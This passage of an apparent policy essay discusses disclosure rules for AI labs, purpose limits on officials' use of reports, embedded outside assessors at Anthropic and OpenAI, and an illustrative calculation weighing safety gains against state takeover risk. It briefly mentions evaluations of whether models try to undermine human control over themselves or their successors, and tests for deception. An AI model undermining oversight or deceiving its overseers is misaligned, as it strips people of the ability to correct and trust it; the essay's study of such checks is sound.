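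Khan makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's blueprint. Under it, a lab would write its own safety framework and report, and could withhold information under categories "broad enough to absorb almost anything". Khan thinks a workable law would have to specify what each report contains, how often and where labs file it, and who settles disputes over redactions. The law would also require labs to file a confidential, unredacted copy with a regulator, which could check whether the public version was complete.

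Giving the regulator a copy of the full report would make it harder for labs to be vague, but it would also give the government far better information. As a compromise, the regulator's staff could read the full report at the lab without taking a copy away. They could still tell colleagues what they had read, but a ministry could not get the file from the regulator.

A disclosure law also needs to define clearly what labs must report. Khan notes that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents companies had to report. If an AI law is vague, a nervous lab will report too little and one that wants attention may report too much.

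### Limiting what officials may do with a report

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a useful model for a purpose limit. Congress wanted companies to tell the government about hacking threats, so it protected them from lawsuits when they shared technical details, such as the address of a hacker's server. Federal agencies may use those details only for purposes listed in the Act, including cybersecurity, responding to a specific threat of death or serious physical or economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes, such as identity theft and spying. Agencies may not use the details to regulate a company's lawful activities, though they may draw on them when writing computer security rules.

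An AI law could not copy this unchanged, because reports would lose much of their safety value if officials could not use them to regulate labs. The law should allow reports to be used for safety regulation and rule out other uses. A clause might read: "No agency may use a report, or anything learned from it, to choose a developer for a compulsory order, a purchase or an acquisition."

The 2015 Act also shows that limiting how information is used does not limit who sees it. The homeland security department automatically passes the details it receives to several other agencies, including the Defense Department. This is sensible for an internet address, because the military has networks to defend. But an official who reads a report on Northgate's model has already learned the one fact that matters. An AI law should limit who receives the report as well as how they may use it, while still letting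 the safety office warn the military that its networks are at risk.

Officials will remember what they read in a lab's disclosures, even if the law limits what they may use it for. American criminal law deals with a similar problem when prosecutors force a witness to testify under immunity. If they later charge that witness, they have to prove that their evidence came from an independent source. An AI law could make the defence ministry prove the same thing before it used emergency powers on a lab. This would protect Northgate from March to June, but once the model was on sale the ministry could cite the launch as its source. Three months might be enough for Northgate to talk to Congress, find allies or go to court, but a purpose limit can't do much more against a determined government.

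The law would also need an exception for emergencies, which a government could abuse. The exception should at least require a named official to give written reasons and to notify Congress within a few days. Congress could also let labs sue over misuse, and it could have an inspector general check the record of who had opened their reports. Judges may defer to the government on national security, so that record is probably more useful than the right to sue.

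Congress let the 2015 Act expire for about six weeks in autumn 2025. The Act had a provision that kept its limits in force for information companies had shared before the expiry date. An AI law needs the same provision, because otherwise a lab's old reports could lose their protection as soon as the law expired.

Legal protection also doesn't guarantee that organisations will keep sharing information. The US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat details shared through the department's automated system fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. A purpose limit might make labs more candid, but there is no direct evidence from AI that it would.

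### Letting outsiders in

Independent assessors could check a lab's claims in detail while keeping most of the evidence out of government files. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both promised to let outsiders work inside their companies. The two companies have so far given outsiders quite different access.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team what it called employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious people or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does and to publish their conclusions. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's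 own risk teams, according to a Ukrainian news article by Сизов, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced that it had signed up four groups in November. Two of them have described their terms in detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project testing whether OpenAI's models try to undermine human control over themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

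| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | About the same tools as Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the lab may remove | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
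| Other limits on publishing | Anthropic has no veto | What staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No results about models that only OpenAI uses |

All three groups may tell readers how redactions affected their work. Transluce will also publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A law could easily copy this safeguard. It places little burden on labs because they can still keep secrets, but it stops them from hiding that they withheld something.

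Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made the same point about the whole OpenAI programme. She told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

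Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because nobody had forced OpenAI to create it, but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also questioned the role of Goodfire, one of the four. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it look more like contract work than inspection, and OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. A law on independent assessors would need rules about such ties.

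The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit for people who fear a secret state project. Northgate's model was internal from March to June. Under Transluce's terms, an assessor who found in those months that it could hack would tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. That keeps an exciting result from the defence ministry, but if the ministry learned of the model another way, the assessor could not warn the public.

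Early access also matters for safety. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. If a law let assessors in only just before a launch, they would miss problems like this.

Voluntary terms can also produce very uneven results. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could all cut material from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, yet METR reported that, except where noted, they had removed nothing important to its conclusions. But in its November assessment of Anthropic, METR reported that most of the best evidence was missing. A law could set the categories for redaction in advance, as Anthropic has now done with METR, and appoint someone other than the lab to decide disputed cases.

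Assessors don't fully shield information from the state. The Federal Trade Commission is already investigating METR, and a government that can demand a lab's records can probably demand an assessor's notes. Assessors' public findings may also alarm people. NPR reports that METR's November assessment prompted calls for regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. Those calls were for limits on the work, not for a state project to speed it up. But they came from people who already wanted stricter rules, so they are a poor guide to how a defence ministry would react.

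### How much takeover risk is a rule worth?

Invented numbers can illustrate how the safety benefit compares with the takeover risk. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 8 percent if AI development stays private with no transparency rule, and that a good rule would cut this to 7 percent because labs would take more care and officials would catch some dangers early.

A takeover could go two ways. There is a 60 percent chance that it speeds up development, in which case the risk of catastrophe is 14 percent. There is a 40 percent chance that it doesn't, in which case the state's caution brings the risk down to 6 percent. The average risk after a takeover is

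0.6 × 14% + 0.4 × 6% = 10.8%.

If there is a 10 percent chance of a takeover without the rule, the total risk without it is

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 10.8% = 8.28%.

Now let p be the chance of a takeover with the rule in force. The total risk is then

(1 − p) × 7% + p × 10.8% = 7% + p × 3.8%.

The rule does more good than harm as long as this is below 8.28 percent, which holds when p is below 1.28 ÷ 3.8, or about 34 percent. The rule could therefore more than triple the chance of a takeover and still leave people slightly safer.

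The result changes a lot if labs respond with vague reports and the rule cuts the private risk only to 7.9 percent. The total is then 7.9% + p × 2.9%, and the limit is p = 0.38 ÷ 2.9, or about 13 percent. A weak rule can add only about three percentage points to the chance of a takeover before it does more harm than good. It could easily add more than that, because a report can be too vague to help a safety office and still interesting enough to bring in the defence ministry.

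Reading the disclosures could also change how officials behave after a takeover. If detailed evidence of control failures lowered the chance of acceleration from 60 to 50 percent, the average risk after a takeover would fall to 10 percent. The limit for the weak rule would then rise from 13 to about 18 percent. If only a quarter of takeovers sped up AI, a takeover would be no more dangerous than private development without a rule. Both rules would then be worth having no matter how much they raised the chance of a takeover.

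The 10 percent starting figure is also open to dispute. In October 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus showed a 20 percent chance, based on 82 forecasters, that the US government would take control of any American AI company or project before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). That forecast is out of date because it came before the Pentagon dispute, Mythos and the Fable 5 shutdown.

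*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports a higher figure from a workshop. On average, participants gave a 34 percent chance that a project led by the US government would be the first to build an AI able to speed up AI research about tenfold, assuming that this happened in the United States by 2035. Subject experts said 40 percent and forecasters 28 percent, and the average uncertainty range was 11 to 61 percent. Participants thought the most likely form was a government-led consortium, at 14 percent, followed by a single private contractor at 9 percent and a government laboratory at 4 percent. Much of the total is therefore closer to soft nationalisation than to a seizure. The match with the 34 percent limit in the example is a coincidence.

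The same calculation with these forecasts as starting points gives different limits.

| Chance of a takeover without a rule | Total risk without a rule | Limit for the good rule | Limit for the weak rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.28% | 34% | 13% |
| 20% | 8.56% | 41% | 23% |
| 34% | 8.95% | 51% | 36% |

The weak rule has room for only two or three extra points in every row, so the starting figure matters less than how far the rule moves it. None of these forecasts estimates that shift. Forecasts of share purchases don't help much either. In June 2026, FutureSearch (2026) gave a 20 percent chance that the federal government would hold some equity in Anthropic by January 2027, but a small stake would not let officials direct the company's research.

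The example also shows roughly how much safety a drafter can give up to make a takeover less likely. Suppose the good rule raises the chance of a takeover from 10 to 15 percent, so that the total risk is 7.57 percent. An amendment meant to reassure labs might make the rule less effective and raise the private risk from 7 to 7.1 percent. It would then be worthwhile only if it brought the chance of a takeover below about 12.7 percent. A ban on using reports to pick targets for compulsory orders might meet that test, since it would barely reduce safety. Letting labs withhold evidence of control failures probably would not, because it would weaken the safety office and leave the defence ministry just as interested in the model.
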